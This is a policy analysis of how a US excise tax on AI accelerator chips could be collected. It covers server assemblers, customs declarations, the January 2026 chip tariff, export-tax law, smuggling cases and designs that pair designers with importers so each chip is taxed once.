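Foxconn claims roughly 40% of the world's AI rack assembly, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai posts 40% sales jump on AI server demand*. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Foxconn leads in Nvidia racks, while Inventec and Wiwynn concentrate on cloud companies' custom chips. All three are expanding production in the United States and Mexico, and one of Foxconn's new factories is in Texas, where American inspectors could visit the production line.

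Assemblers keep little of their revenue as profit. Foxconn's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 6.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and its net profit was 2.45% of revenue, according to Hon Hai's *FY 2026Q3 has been approved by the BOD* (2026). Quanta's gross margin fell from 8.58% in the second quarter of 2024 to 6.85% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Borecraft's *AI server ODMs are running into awkward math*. Quanta's managers blamed the growing share of AI servers in its sales, because expensive chips raise an assembler's revenue much faster than its profit.

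Supermicro's margin has varied more. Supermicro (2026) reported a margin of 6.3% for the last quarter of 2025, and AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings* gives 12.7% for the quarter that ended in September 2026. Nvidia's margin was 74.8%.

One server can pass through two of these companies. *Wistron rumored to win Oracle AI server order as new customers expand* (Lee, 2026) reports that Wistron has won AI server orders from HPE and Lenovo. Wistron might therefore build a server that HPE then sells to a data centre. If the tax fell due when the server left Wistron's factory, Wistron might not yet know the final buyer. If Wistron could ship it to HPE untaxed, the tax would fall due at the final sale, but registered firms could then trade untaxed servers among themselves, as fuel wholesalers once did with gasoline.

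Nvidia may also take over part of the assembly. TrendForce News' *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) described an analyst's suggestion that Nvidia could start supplying its partners with nearly complete server units for its Vera Rubin racks. A company that put those units into a rack would install no accelerators itself, so if the law defined the assembler as the firm that installs the accelerators, the tax would fall on Nvidia or its contractor.

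### When the customer owns the chips

DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that Foxconn distinguishes between "buy and sell" and "consign" arrangements. In a buy-and-sell arrangement, the assembler buys the accelerators and resells them inside a finished server. In a consign arrangement, the customer buys the accelerators, keeps title to them and sends them to the assembler, which charges for its work and any parts it bought.

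The choice can greatly change the assembler's bill. Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators costs $7.8 million from a contract manufacturer. The accelerators make up $3.96 million of that, at $55,000 each, while the manufacturer's own contribution is only about $150,000. A 10% tax on the accelerators would be $396,000, or 5.1% of the rack's price. The table shows what a 5.1% tax on the assembler's bill would raise under different arrangements.

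| Who buys the parts | Assembler's bill | Tax on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler buys everything | $7.8 million | $396,000 |
| Customer supplies the accelerators | $3.84 million | $195,000 |
| Customer supplies all the parts | $150,000 | $7,600 |

Taxing only the chips wouldn't solve the problem, because an assembler working with a customer's chips has no chip price to report and may never learn what the customer paid. The customer may have negotiated a large discount that both it and the designer want to keep secret, particularly from a factory that also builds servers for the customer's competitors.

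More customers seem to be buying and financing their own chips. Morgan Stanley notes that Foxconn has discussed this arrangement with investors and that Quanta expected some projects to switch to it in the second half of 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how many projects will switch, so a forecast of revenue from an ad valorem tax on assemblers would be unreliable.

The tax would also encourage the change. In the table, a cloud company that supplied all the parts would save about $388,000 in tax on an identical rack. A specific tax would remove that incentive, because at $5,500 per accelerator it would be $396,000 per rack whoever bought the parts.

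Another solution is to make the chips' owner pay, as the existing rules for manufacturers' excises usually would. A cloud company that sent its own accelerators to Foxconn could owe the tax on the completed server, while Foxconn only reported the number of chips, as terminal operators report quantities of fuel. But the data centre's owner would then remit the tax instead of the assembler.

### Paying the tax before the customer pays

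An assembler that bought and resold the accelerators would have a price to report, but it might owe the tax before its customer had paid. Suppose a contract manufacturer must pay the tax 30 days after shipping a Rubin rack, and its customer pays after 90 days. The manufacturer would have to cover $396,000 in tax for 60 days, more than 2.6 times what it earns on the rack before overheads.

At any time, the manufacturer would be waiting for its customers to reimburse about $792 million of tax. If it borrowed the money at 6% a year, interest would cost about $3,900 per rack, or 2.6% of its $150,000. This would be noticeable but not ruinous, because an assembler that buys its own chips already has to finance most of a $7.8 million rack, and the tax would increase the amount it finances by about 5%.

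The greater danger is that a customer never pays. If a start-up took 100 racks and went bankrupt, the manufacturer would lose $39.6 million in tax alone, as much as it earns on about 265 racks. An assembler working with customers' chips would be in a worse position, because it may have little of its own money in each rack but would have to find $396,000 to pay the tax on it.

Governments can ease the problem by setting a later deadline. If the tax were due after 90 days, the manufacturer could collect the money before sending it on. But this one company would then owe the government about $1.2 billion at any time, and the government could lose much of it if the company failed.

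A bond could protect the government while it waited. If a bank guaranteed the $1.2 billion for a fee of 1% a year (an invented rate), the guarantee would cost about $990 per rack. Large assemblers could probably afford this, but banks might refuse smaller ones or demand more collateral than they had. The law would also need a high cap on the bond, or none, because the $250,000 cap for a cigarette factory would not cover the tax on even one Rubin rack.

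The law could also require assemblers to show the tax as a separate line on the invoice. The assembler could then ask for that amount before delivery, even if it gave the customer longer to pay for the server. Congress could let the assembler report a customer who refused to pay the tax and leave the IRS to pursue the debt. This would work reasonably well with large American data centre companies, which have plenty of assets the IRS could seize, but it would do little about a shell company with no assets.

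### What an assembler can report

To build and test a server, an assembler has to know exactly which accelerators go into it. The assembler can record their serial numbers, match them to the server's serial number and keep the delivery address.

For example, ASRock Rack, part of Taiwan's Pegatron group, won an order for 587 servers with Nvidia B200 accelerators (Chong Jing, 2026, *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers*). Datasection, a Japanese company, is buying them for its data centre near Bangkok, where they will serve American companies. If each server holds eight accelerators, a common configuration, ASRock Rack could report 4,696 chips, their owner and their destination. A US tax based on where chips are installed would not cover these chips, even though their users are American.

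A tax authority could compare such reports with the designers' records. Suppose Nvidia reported sending 50,000 accelerators to Quanta in a month. Quanta would have to show that it had put them into servers, returned them or kept them in stock. If it could account for only 49,000, an auditor could search for the other 1,000 by serial number.

Reports from assemblers would also help separate taxed chips from untaxed ones. Stolarski and colleagues put the average price of a server with GPUs at nearly $170,200. Eight B200s alone would cost about $280,000, so many of these servers must contain fewer or cheaper chips. An assembler, like a packager, could rely on a government register of taxable models.

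Some buyers purchase an ordinary server and install the accelerators themselves. IDC, a market research firm, classifies these machines as having no accelerator because it counts servers as sold. A tax on assemblers would also miss these chips, because buyers add them after the sale. Congress could treat anyone who installs an untaxed accelerator as its assembler, but then some data centre owners would have to remit the tax, and the IRS would have to find them.

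### Servers that allegedly went to China

Export controls test whether assemblers know where their servers end up. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted accelerators to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

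Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used false records of the final user and showed inspectors non-working replicas of the servers. They allegedly deceived the manufacturer's own compliance staff, among others. An honest assembler could therefore unknowingly give a tax authority a false destination.

One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and the company has cut ties with all three.

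The Megaspeed investigation concerns a buyer further downstream, the Singapore cloud company that appears in Nvidia's disclosures about its internal records. The Commerce Department began examining possible export violations in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

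Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ widely. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts them at nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), citing the New York Times, puts them at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024.

The different dates probably don't explain the gap. If they did, and $4.8 billion were close to the full amount, Megaspeed would have had to buy about $7 billion of chips in roughly three months before June 2024. The newspapers may have counted different transactions, for example by including or excluding chips that Megaspeed bought through server makers. The lower figure is also only a minimum.

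These values give a rough idea of how many chips were involved. Morgan Stanley estimates that accelerators made up about 65% of the cost of an Nvidia Blackwell rack. If the same share applied to the servers in the Supermicro case and each accelerator cost $35,000, the $510 million of servers would contain about 9,500 accelerators, and the full $2.5 billion about 46,000. Megaspeed's purchases would come to about 137,000 accelerators on the lower figure and 343,000 on the higher one.

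Even if every one of those chips had gone to China, they would have been worth at most about $13.6 billion, or roughly 4% of Nvidia's nearly $350 billion in revenue over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The true figure for these two cases could be much lower, because investigators have not shown that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Total smuggling could be higher, because the calculation leaves out other cases, detected or not. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since the Trump administration took office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

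### Would a 10% tax attract the same people?

The clearest parallel under a chip tax would be a false claim for an export refund. Suppose an assembler could reclaim $3,500 for every accelerator it sent abroad. A dishonest customer could order servers for a warehouse in Malaysia, then have them installed in Ohio. The assembler would claim the refund in good faith, and convincing replicas might fool an inspector who visited the warehouse. In December 2026 Congress was considering bills to require location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Tamper-resistant trackers would be better evidence for a refund than delivery papers.

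A tax would still create a weaker motive for smuggling than an export ban does. A Chinese company that can't legally buy an accelerator may be willing to pay far more than the normal price. A data centre in Ohio could buy the same chip legally, so smuggling would save it no more than the tax. If the extra shipping, false companies and risk of seizure cost 15% of the price of a $35,000 chip (another invented figure), the Chinese buyer might still want it, but the Ohio data centre would spend $5,250 to avoid a $3,500 tax. Cigarette smuggling is more profitable because state and local taxes can make up a large part of the price of a pack.

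But a tax of 10% is high enough to attract fraud that doesn't involve hiding the goods. In 1987 the federal tax on gasoline was about a tenth of the pump price, yet daisy chains flourished. Like a burn company, a small server reseller could buy 1,000 untaxed accelerators, charge its customers $3.5 million for the tax, and close before its return was due. Foxconn or Dell would have far too much to lose to try this, so the government could let only large or well-guaranteed companies hold untaxed chips and make everyone else buy them with the tax already paid.

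Large American data centres would also be poor places to hide untaxed accelerators. Their owners normally deduct equipment costs from their taxable income, which gives the IRS a record of their purchases. A profitable company that hid the purchase of a $35,000 accelerator would give up a deduction worth $7,350 at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, more than twice what it saved on the chip tax.

That protection is weaker for a start-up with no profits to tax, and it doesn't help if a data centre has an invoice that falsely shows the tax as paid. An auditor could detect the false invoice by checking the accelerator's serial number against the assembler's tax return. This check would work for a server built in Texas, but for one built abroad, the government would need the same information from the importer.

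## Could it be collected at customs?

Customs would be the quickest place to start. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) works at more than 300 ports of entry, can hold goods until somebody guarantees the duty, and already collects the excise on imported alcohol and tobacco. It can also reach foreign designers, because their chips need an importer just as Nvidia's do. But most accelerators enter the country inside boards and servers, where the paperwork may not list them, and chips made and used in the United States never pass through customs.

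### Getting a server across the border

Suppose a cloud company buys servers from a factory in Mexico and has them trucked to Texas. The importer of record could be the cloud company, the factory or a customs broker acting for either. A foreign importer needs an agent in the United States and a bond. The importer must describe the servers, state their country of origin, give each item a product code and declare its value. US law requires the importer to take reasonable care over these details and keep the records for five years.

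The product code comes from the Harmonized System, an international list of goods. The first six digits mean the same thing in almost every trading country, and the United States adds four more. Officers open some shipments, but CBP mostly works from documents.

The importer calculates the duty and normally pays it within ten working days of the goods' release. CBP can revise the bill later and usually closes the file after about ten months.

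Regular importers post a yearly bond, usually for 10% of the duties, taxes and fees they paid in the previous 12 months, with a minimum of $50,000. The bond grows with the tax, unlike a cigarette factory's bond, which is capped. A company that had paid $1 billion would need a $100 million bond.

A new importer has no payment history, so CBP has to base its first bond on expected imports, which a dishonest company could understate. A shell company that declared 100 servers with eight accelerators each as ordinary machines would avoid $2.8 million of tax at $3,500 per chip, and it might have closed by the time CBP noticed. In 2016 GAO reported that importers had not paid about $2.3 billion of antidumping and related duties on goods that entered between fiscal 2001 and 2014. Those duties are unusually hard to collect because the government sets the final rate after the goods arrive. A chip tax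 with a fixed rate would leave less to collect later if the importer's first declaration was honest.

An importer can postpone the duty by taking goods into a foreign-trade zone, a secure site inside the country that customs law treats as outside it when charging duty. A Texas server factory in such a zone could bring in accelerators untaxed, build them into servers, and pay the duty when the servers left for an American data centre. It would pay no duty on servers it shipped to Brazil.

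A factory in a US foreign-trade zone can ordinarily choose to pay the duty rate for its finished product instead of the rate for its parts. If the law taxed accelerators but not servers, a factory could avoid the tax by building the accelerators into servers in the zone. The US government prevented this for steel and aluminium in 2018 by fixing the duty when the metal entered the zone, and it could do the same for chips.

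Importers can claim back 99% of most duties if they export the goods within five years, a refund called drawback. A chip tax at the border would probably lead to few claims, because most accelerators for foreign data centres don't need to pass through the United States.

### Finding accelerators in the trade figures

The United States has a ten-digit customs code for GPUs, but the imports recorded under it don't reliably show how many enter the country. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that these imports were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest that GPUs often cross the border inside graphics cards or servers, which have their own codes.

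To measure the AI trade, they instead added up three broader codes:

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other units of data processing machines | Nvidia HGX board, which carries the accelerators in a server |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics card |

An accelerator could therefore enter under any of four codes, depending on how much of a machine has been assembled around it. The codes also cover ordinary servers and gaming cards, so a tax on everything in the three categories would also fall on many products unrelated to AI.

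Even governments disagree about which code applies. The United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade between them under the three codes in July 2025. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, but Taiwan put less under that code than under either of the other two. An auditor comparing the two sets of records, as the IRS compares fuel terminals' reports with pipelines', could confirm the total but not the type of product. If Congress taxed only one of the codes, importers would also have an incentive to use another.

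World trade under the three codes came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65% in a year. That total probably counts some chips twice, because Mexico assembles servers for the American market and imports many of the components from Taiwan. Taiwan's own exports to the United States under these codes reached about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. De Soyres and colleagues note that imports had surged in the first quarter, partly because companies were rushing to get ahead of new tariffs. Buyers could also stock up before a chip tax began, unless the government taxed recent stock too.

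The trade has since grown. Hsiao reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026. Stolarski and colleagues' figures imply that servers with accelerators made up 69% of world server revenue in the second quarter, and Morgan Stanley put accelerators at about 65% of the cost of a Blackwell rack. If both shares applied to American imports, the accelerators were worth roughly $64 billion, and a 10% tax on them would have raised about $6.4 billion in six months.

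That figure is probably too low because it leaves out boards and modules that entered under the other two codes to be assembled in American factories. Nvidia alone had $164.3 billion of data centre revenue worldwide in the six months to July 2026, although that includes networking equipment and chips that went to other countries.

### What is the declared value of a chip?

US customs law normally values goods at the price the buyer pays for them when they are sold for export to the United States. If the buyer supplied any parts free of charge, the importer must add their value to that price. For example, when a cloud company sends its own accelerators to a Mexican factory, the factory may bill it $3.84 million for a rack that would otherwise cost $7.8 million. A tax on server assemblers based on that bill would miss the $3.96 million of accelerators, but at the border the cloud company would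 have to add their value back.

The same rule excludes design work done in the United States, which accounts for much of an Nvidia chip's value. A server maker that bought a B200 in Taiwan for $35,000 would normally declare that price when importing it. An American designer importing the same chip from its own contractors might declare little more than the production cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $6,400. A 10% tax would then be about $640 instead of $3,500.

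Designers would therefore have a strong reason to import the chips themselves and sell them after they cleared customs. A cloud company would get a similar advantage on chips that it designed in the United States for its own use. Other importers can sometimes declare the lower price from an earlier sale in a chain of sales, if the goods were clearly bound for the United States from the start. CBP has rules to stop related companies from inventing prices, but the low value would be legal in these cases.

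Taxing the whole server creates a different distortion. In the earlier example of a $250,000 server with eight $20,000 accelerators, a 25% charge on the server is $62,500. If the accelerators entered on their own and an American factory built the rest of the machine from domestic parts, the charge would be only $40,000. The extra $22,500 falls on the other parts of the foreign server.

Taxing only the chips inside a server would avoid this, but the importer would then need a separate price for them, which the designer and the server maker may not want to reveal.

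With a specific tax, CBP would instead need to know the number and model of the accelerators in each shipment, which the product code does not show. The United States could require importers to declare both, along with serial numbers, without waiting for other countries to change the international list of product codes.

### The tariff of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the United States began charging a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, and of products containing them, from any country. The tariff was imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It is the closest existing test of a chip tax at the border, although it has mainly been used so far to charge for sales to China.

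The tariff combines the three product codes with a technical test. The test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory, must also fall within a narrow range.

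| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Meets the technical test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The first range covers scores between 14,000 and 17,500 with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000. The second covers scores between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The H100 falls outside both ranges because its memory is slower than the H200's, and the B200 does because it is too powerful.

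An upper limit makes sense for a tariff aimed at the particular chips the government had decided to let China buy. A general excise would need a lower limit and no upper one, because a designer could avoid a tax with an upper limit by making a better chip. The tariff's list of codes also omits the code for bare integrated circuits, so the tariff appears not to cover an accelerator imported without a board.

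A chip that meets the test can still enter free of the tariff if it is for one of seven uses, including repairs, research, startups, the public sector and American data centres. The importer claims an exemption by entering a different code on its declaration. For a $250,000 server full of H200s, the code determines whether the importer owes $62,500 or nothing.

Some of these exemptions would be hard for a customs officer to check. A qualifying data centre must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an importer that supplies several data centres has to know which building a server will go to and what that building was planned for. "Startup" means an emerging growth company, a category in securities law that can include firms with about $1 billion in annual revenue. A startup could also sell its servers to another company after they cleared customs. Some goods have a lower duty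 if they are used for a particular purpose, and older customs rules require the importer to prove within three years that the buyer used them that way. A chip tax with exemptions would need a similar rule.

The tariff's technical test must explain much of why the $143.2 billion of processing units came in with no meaningful tariff paid, though Hsiao attributes this to the data centre exemption. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) also says the exemption has kept the tariff from affecting the AI construction boom. But Blackwell made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in the quarter to July 2026, and Blackwell chips like the B200 are too powerful to be covered. Their importers had no need to claim an exemption, so the $143.2 billion is weak evidence of whether CBP can police one.

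### A detour through the United States

Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan and would not otherwise need to pass through the United States to reach Chinese customers. The export rule of January 2026 requires them to be tested there first, so they enter as imports and CBP can charge the 25% duty. After the test, the exporter can ship the chips to China if it has a licence.

If ordinary drawback applied, the exporter could reclaim 99% of the duty, so the scheme would raise little money unless the government refused that refund. In a general excise, the refund would usually be desirable because it keeps the tax off chips used only abroad.

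Nvidia had reported no H200 sales under the scheme by February 2026. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, later told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the declared value equalled the selling price, the tariff on those chips came to $600 million. It would have been less if Nvidia imported the chips itself at a value closer to their production cost. Nvidia has apparently not disclosed the duty.

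The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter. Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips and that its forecast included no sales of them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

China has restricted imports of the H200 even though the United States approved ten Chinese buyers. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. If those chips took the legal route, somebody paid the tariff before knowing whether the final customers could receive them. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the tariff on that stock would have been $3.75 billion. Collecting at the border can therefore tie up a lot of money if a sale later falls through. Under a general excise, a foreign-trade zone or a drawback claim would normally relieve the importer of the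 tax.

### Is it legal to charge for exports this way?

The Export Clause of the US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It limits Congress as well as the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) considers whether the H200 scheme breaks this rule and whether the two statutes behind the scheme permit it.

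In the government's favour, it charges the 25% when chips enter the country, not when they leave. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country, and it would not apply to a Chinese order filled with American-made chips. Opponents reply that the exemptions for domestic use are so broad that the tariff may fall only on chips bound for China. Those chips would enter the United States only because the government insists on testing them there.

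The Supreme Court has interpreted the Export Clause broadly. It has struck down taxes on insurance for exported goods and on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment. It allows general taxes that do not single out exports, such as an income tax on a company that mainly exports, and fees that match the cost of a government service. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the tariff would count as such a fee, because it depends on the chips' value. A laboratory's costs do not rise in proportion to that value.

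Section 232 authorises the president to "adjust the imports" of a product, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this can include charging money. In February 2026, the court contrasted Section 232 with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which it ruled did not authorise tariffs. But the H200 scheme seems to increase imports in order to tax them, which raises a separate question about whether Section 232 authorises it. Its defenders can argue that the scheme still encourages companies to make chips in the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232.

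The other statute, the Export Control Reform Act, forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. The government charges the 25% under a different law, and no court seems to have decided whether the ban still applies.

Few people may be able to bring the question to court. Nvidia and AMD would gain little from winning, because the government could respond by refusing their licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for access to its records.

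Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, opened an inquiry on 12 November 2026. In their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they call the scheme an apparently unconstitutional export tax and ask the Commerce Department to preserve its records on the tariff, the licences and its contacts with Nvidia. With their party in the minority in both chambers, they could not issue subpoenas on their own. Citing the New York Times, they also say the department approved sales to companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If officials missed that when reviewing individual licence applications, customs officers would probably struggle to verify thousands of declarations about where servers were going.

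A general excise would avoid most of these problems. Congress can impose a tax directly, without relying on the president's powers over imports or on the licensing system. But Congress could not tax goods already on their way abroad. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled for the sporting goods company Spalding, which had sold bats and balls to an export agent for a customer in Venezuela. The law taxed all manufacturers' sales of such goods, but the court held that the export began when Spalding delivered them to the shipping company. A chip excise would therefore need an exemption or a refund for exports, wherever the government collected it.

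### Plans for a wider tariff

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that the administration might also scrap the data centre exemption. The Commerce Department's review of the data centre market was due on 1 July, but the department had not published it by late August, according to The Next Web.

The government does not appear to have adopted the wider tariff by early December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming but would exempt companies that committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The tax on a chip would then depend partly on a company's investment promises. If TSMC's planned $265 billion investment earned an exemption for everything the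 company makes, the tariff would miss nearly all leading accelerators.

In late November the administration proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). China called industrial overcapacity, the stated reason for the tariffs, "a false issue". Tariffs of this kind depend on where a product comes from. A server whose final assembly took place in Taiwan could therefore face a different rate from one finished in Mexico, even if the accelerators inside were identical.

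The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members would pay much of a wider tariff, has estimated the effect of charging data centres the 25%. It assumes that 78% of spending on a data centre goes on computing equipment and that 80% of that equipment is imported, which makes the tariff equivalent to a 15.6% tax on the cost of a data centre. The association predicts that this would cost the economy about $90 billion a year and put 243,000 jobs at risk. It expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the AI data centre capacity planned for 2026 to 2030.

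The 15.6% is simple arithmetic, but The Next Web points out that the 80% is an estimate, not a customs figure. Ending the exemption would also not be enough for the calculation to hold, because most new servers would still enter untaxed as long as the technical test leaves out Blackwell.

### Chips that never cross the border

An accelerator that goes straight from a packaging plant in Arizona to a data centre in Texas would owe nothing at customs. Very few chips can take that route today, but more will once the first large American packaging plants open, probably in 2028 and 2029.

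The tax could speed up the change. Suppose a Taiwanese plant charges $1,000 to package an accelerator that would be taxed $3,500 on entering the United States. An American plant could charge almost $4,500 for the same work and still win the order. The American plant might import the dies and memory, but a tax on finished accelerators would not apply to them.

If American data centres installed 5 million accelerators a year, a $3,500 tax on each would raise $17.5 billion. A tax collected only at the border would miss $350 million of that if 2% of the chips were packaged in the United States, and $5.25 billion if 30% were. The number of chips and the shares are hypothetical, but the loss would grow with each new American packaging plant.

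Politicians who want more factories might welcome a customs tax that brings production home, and the Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of the January tariff could defend it on those grounds. A finance ministry would find the tax less attractive, because it would raise less money as production moved home.

Under trade law, a charge that applies only to imports is a tariff. In the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the United States promised not to charge tariffs on computers, their parts or semiconductors. The January tariff relies on a claim of national security, which would be harder to make for a tax meant to raise revenue. World Trade Organization rules allow a country to collect an internal tax on imports at the border, provided it taxes similar domestic goods at least as heavily. The United States could therefore collect a chip excise at customs on imported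 accelerators, but Congress would have to require someone else to remit the tax on those packaged in Arizona.

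## How could collection points be combined so that each chip is taxed once?

A tax on domestic sales would miss accelerators that arrive inside foreign servers, and a tax at the border would miss those packaged in Arizona. Older excises avoid such gaps by collecting from both a domestic company and an importer.

The US Superfund taxes, which help pay for cleaning up polluted sites, include one tax on chemicals and another on imported substances made with them. The chemical tax falls on anyone who makes or imports one of 42 chemicals, according to the IRS's *Superfund chemical excise taxes* (2022). The official list had 151 taxable substances in June 2022, and the government can add one if taxable chemicals make up more than 20% of the weight or value of its materials. An American company that exports a listed substance can claim back the tax on the chemicals in it. Congress prevented double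 taxation by exempting from the substance tax any sale that the chemical tax already covers, according to OpenJurist's *26 USC 4671*.

The American tyre tax is a simpler model for chips. The statute, published by GovInfo, treats a company that imports a vehicle as the importer of the tyres on it. Congress could likewise treat the importer of a server as the importer of the accelerators inside it. Unlike a 20% test, this rule would cover an expensive server with only one cheap accelerator.

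Congress would have to be careful about which exemptions it copied from the ozone tax. The IRS explained in a notice that computers assembled abroad from American components were not taxed on import. That presumably did little harm, because American factories had already paid tax on their solvents. But an accelerator packaged in Arizona could be exported to Mexico untaxed, and under the same exemption it could return inside a server without anyone paying the tax.

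### Proof that somebody has already paid

Having two remitters can also lead to the same chip being taxed twice. If a designer pays $3,500 on an accelerator and the importer of the server containing it pays the same amount, the total tax on the chip is $7,000.

US fuel tax rules allow a refund of a second tax on the same fuel, using a document called the first taxpayer's report. In an example in the eCFR's *Taxable fuel; conditions for refunds of taxable fuel tax under section 4081(e)*, company A owns 10,000 gallons of gasoline on a barge and sells it to company B. Because B is unregistered, A owes the tax. A pays it, reports the sale to the IRS and gives B a copy of the report. B sells the fuel to company C and passes on the report with a signed statement of its own. C owes tax when the fuel leaves the terminal. C pays, attaches both documents to a refund claim and gets its money back.

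If A never paid, C gets no refund, even if C's own paperwork is in order. This protects the government at the expense of an honest buyer that trusted the wrong supplier. C must also declare that it has not charged its customer for the second tax, because otherwise a refund would let it recover the same money twice.

Under a chip tax, this check could happen before the second payment, because each accelerator, unlike fuel from different sellers mixed in a tank, can have its own serial number in a government register. An importer could look up the eight accelerators in a server before buying it and find out whether any tax would be due.

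### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a packager in Taiwan finishes eight accelerators. An American designer's Singapore affiliate sells them to a server maker, which builds them into a server in Mexico. A cloud company imports the server and installs it in Texas. If the tax is $3,500 per accelerator, the total should be $28,000.

Many servers take the last part of this route. Mexico exported $82.9 billion of computer servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Mexico’s Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026), and 93.9% of its server exports over the previous 12 months went to the United States. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in that half-year, so a factory in Taiwan may have installed some of the accelerators before the machines reached Mexico.

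The table sets out three possible designs. The penalties are only suggestions.

| | A: Designers, backed by importers | B: Importers and packagers | C: Data centre operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remitter | Registered designer, for its whole corporate group; importer for any chip without proof of payment | Importer or US packager, or the registered firm that takes over the untaxed chip | Operator |
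| Taxable event | Sale of a chip for US use; otherwise entry through customs | Entry through customs or removal from a US packaging plant, postponed while a registered firm holds the chip | Installation in a US data centre |
| Proof | Register entry showing payment for that serial number | Transfer record confirmed by both firms, then a payment record | Operator's tax return, checked against suppliers' reports |
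| Refund | To the designer, if a taxed chip goes abroad | Only if a chip goes abroad after somebody has paid | Almost none |
| Penalty | Double tax on chips an importer hides; loss of registration for a dishonest designer | Sender owes the tax on any transfer the recipient does not confirm; loss of registration for fraud | Double tax on chips an operator hides; fines for suppliers that leave chips out of their reports |

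### Design A: designers pay, and importers pay on the rest

The server maker tells the Singapore affiliate that the eight accelerators are for an American data centre. The affiliate adds $28,000 to its invoice, the American parent sends the money to the IRS, and the IRS marks the eight serial numbers as paid. When the server reaches Texas, the importer lists the numbers on its customs declaration and owes nothing more.

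If the server maker doesn't know where the server will go, or lies about it, the affiliate sells the chips untaxed, and the importer owes the $28,000 at the border. The importer would also owe the tax on chips from a foreign designer that had never registered. Design A therefore lets designers collect most of the tax without having to know every chip's destination.

A repair could cause a double charge. If one accelerator fails in the Mexican factory and the server maker replaces it with an untaxed one from its stock, the importer would owe $3,500 on the replacement, although the designer has already paid the tax on eight chips. The server maker's build record, which links each chip to a server, would show the swap. The IRS could then transfer the payment to the new serial number.

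An importer could try to avoid the tax by falsely declaring that a server contains no accelerators. The designer's report would show eight untaxed chips going to Mexico, with no record that they entered the United States or any other country. The server maker might still have them in stock, but an auditor would know which factory to check.

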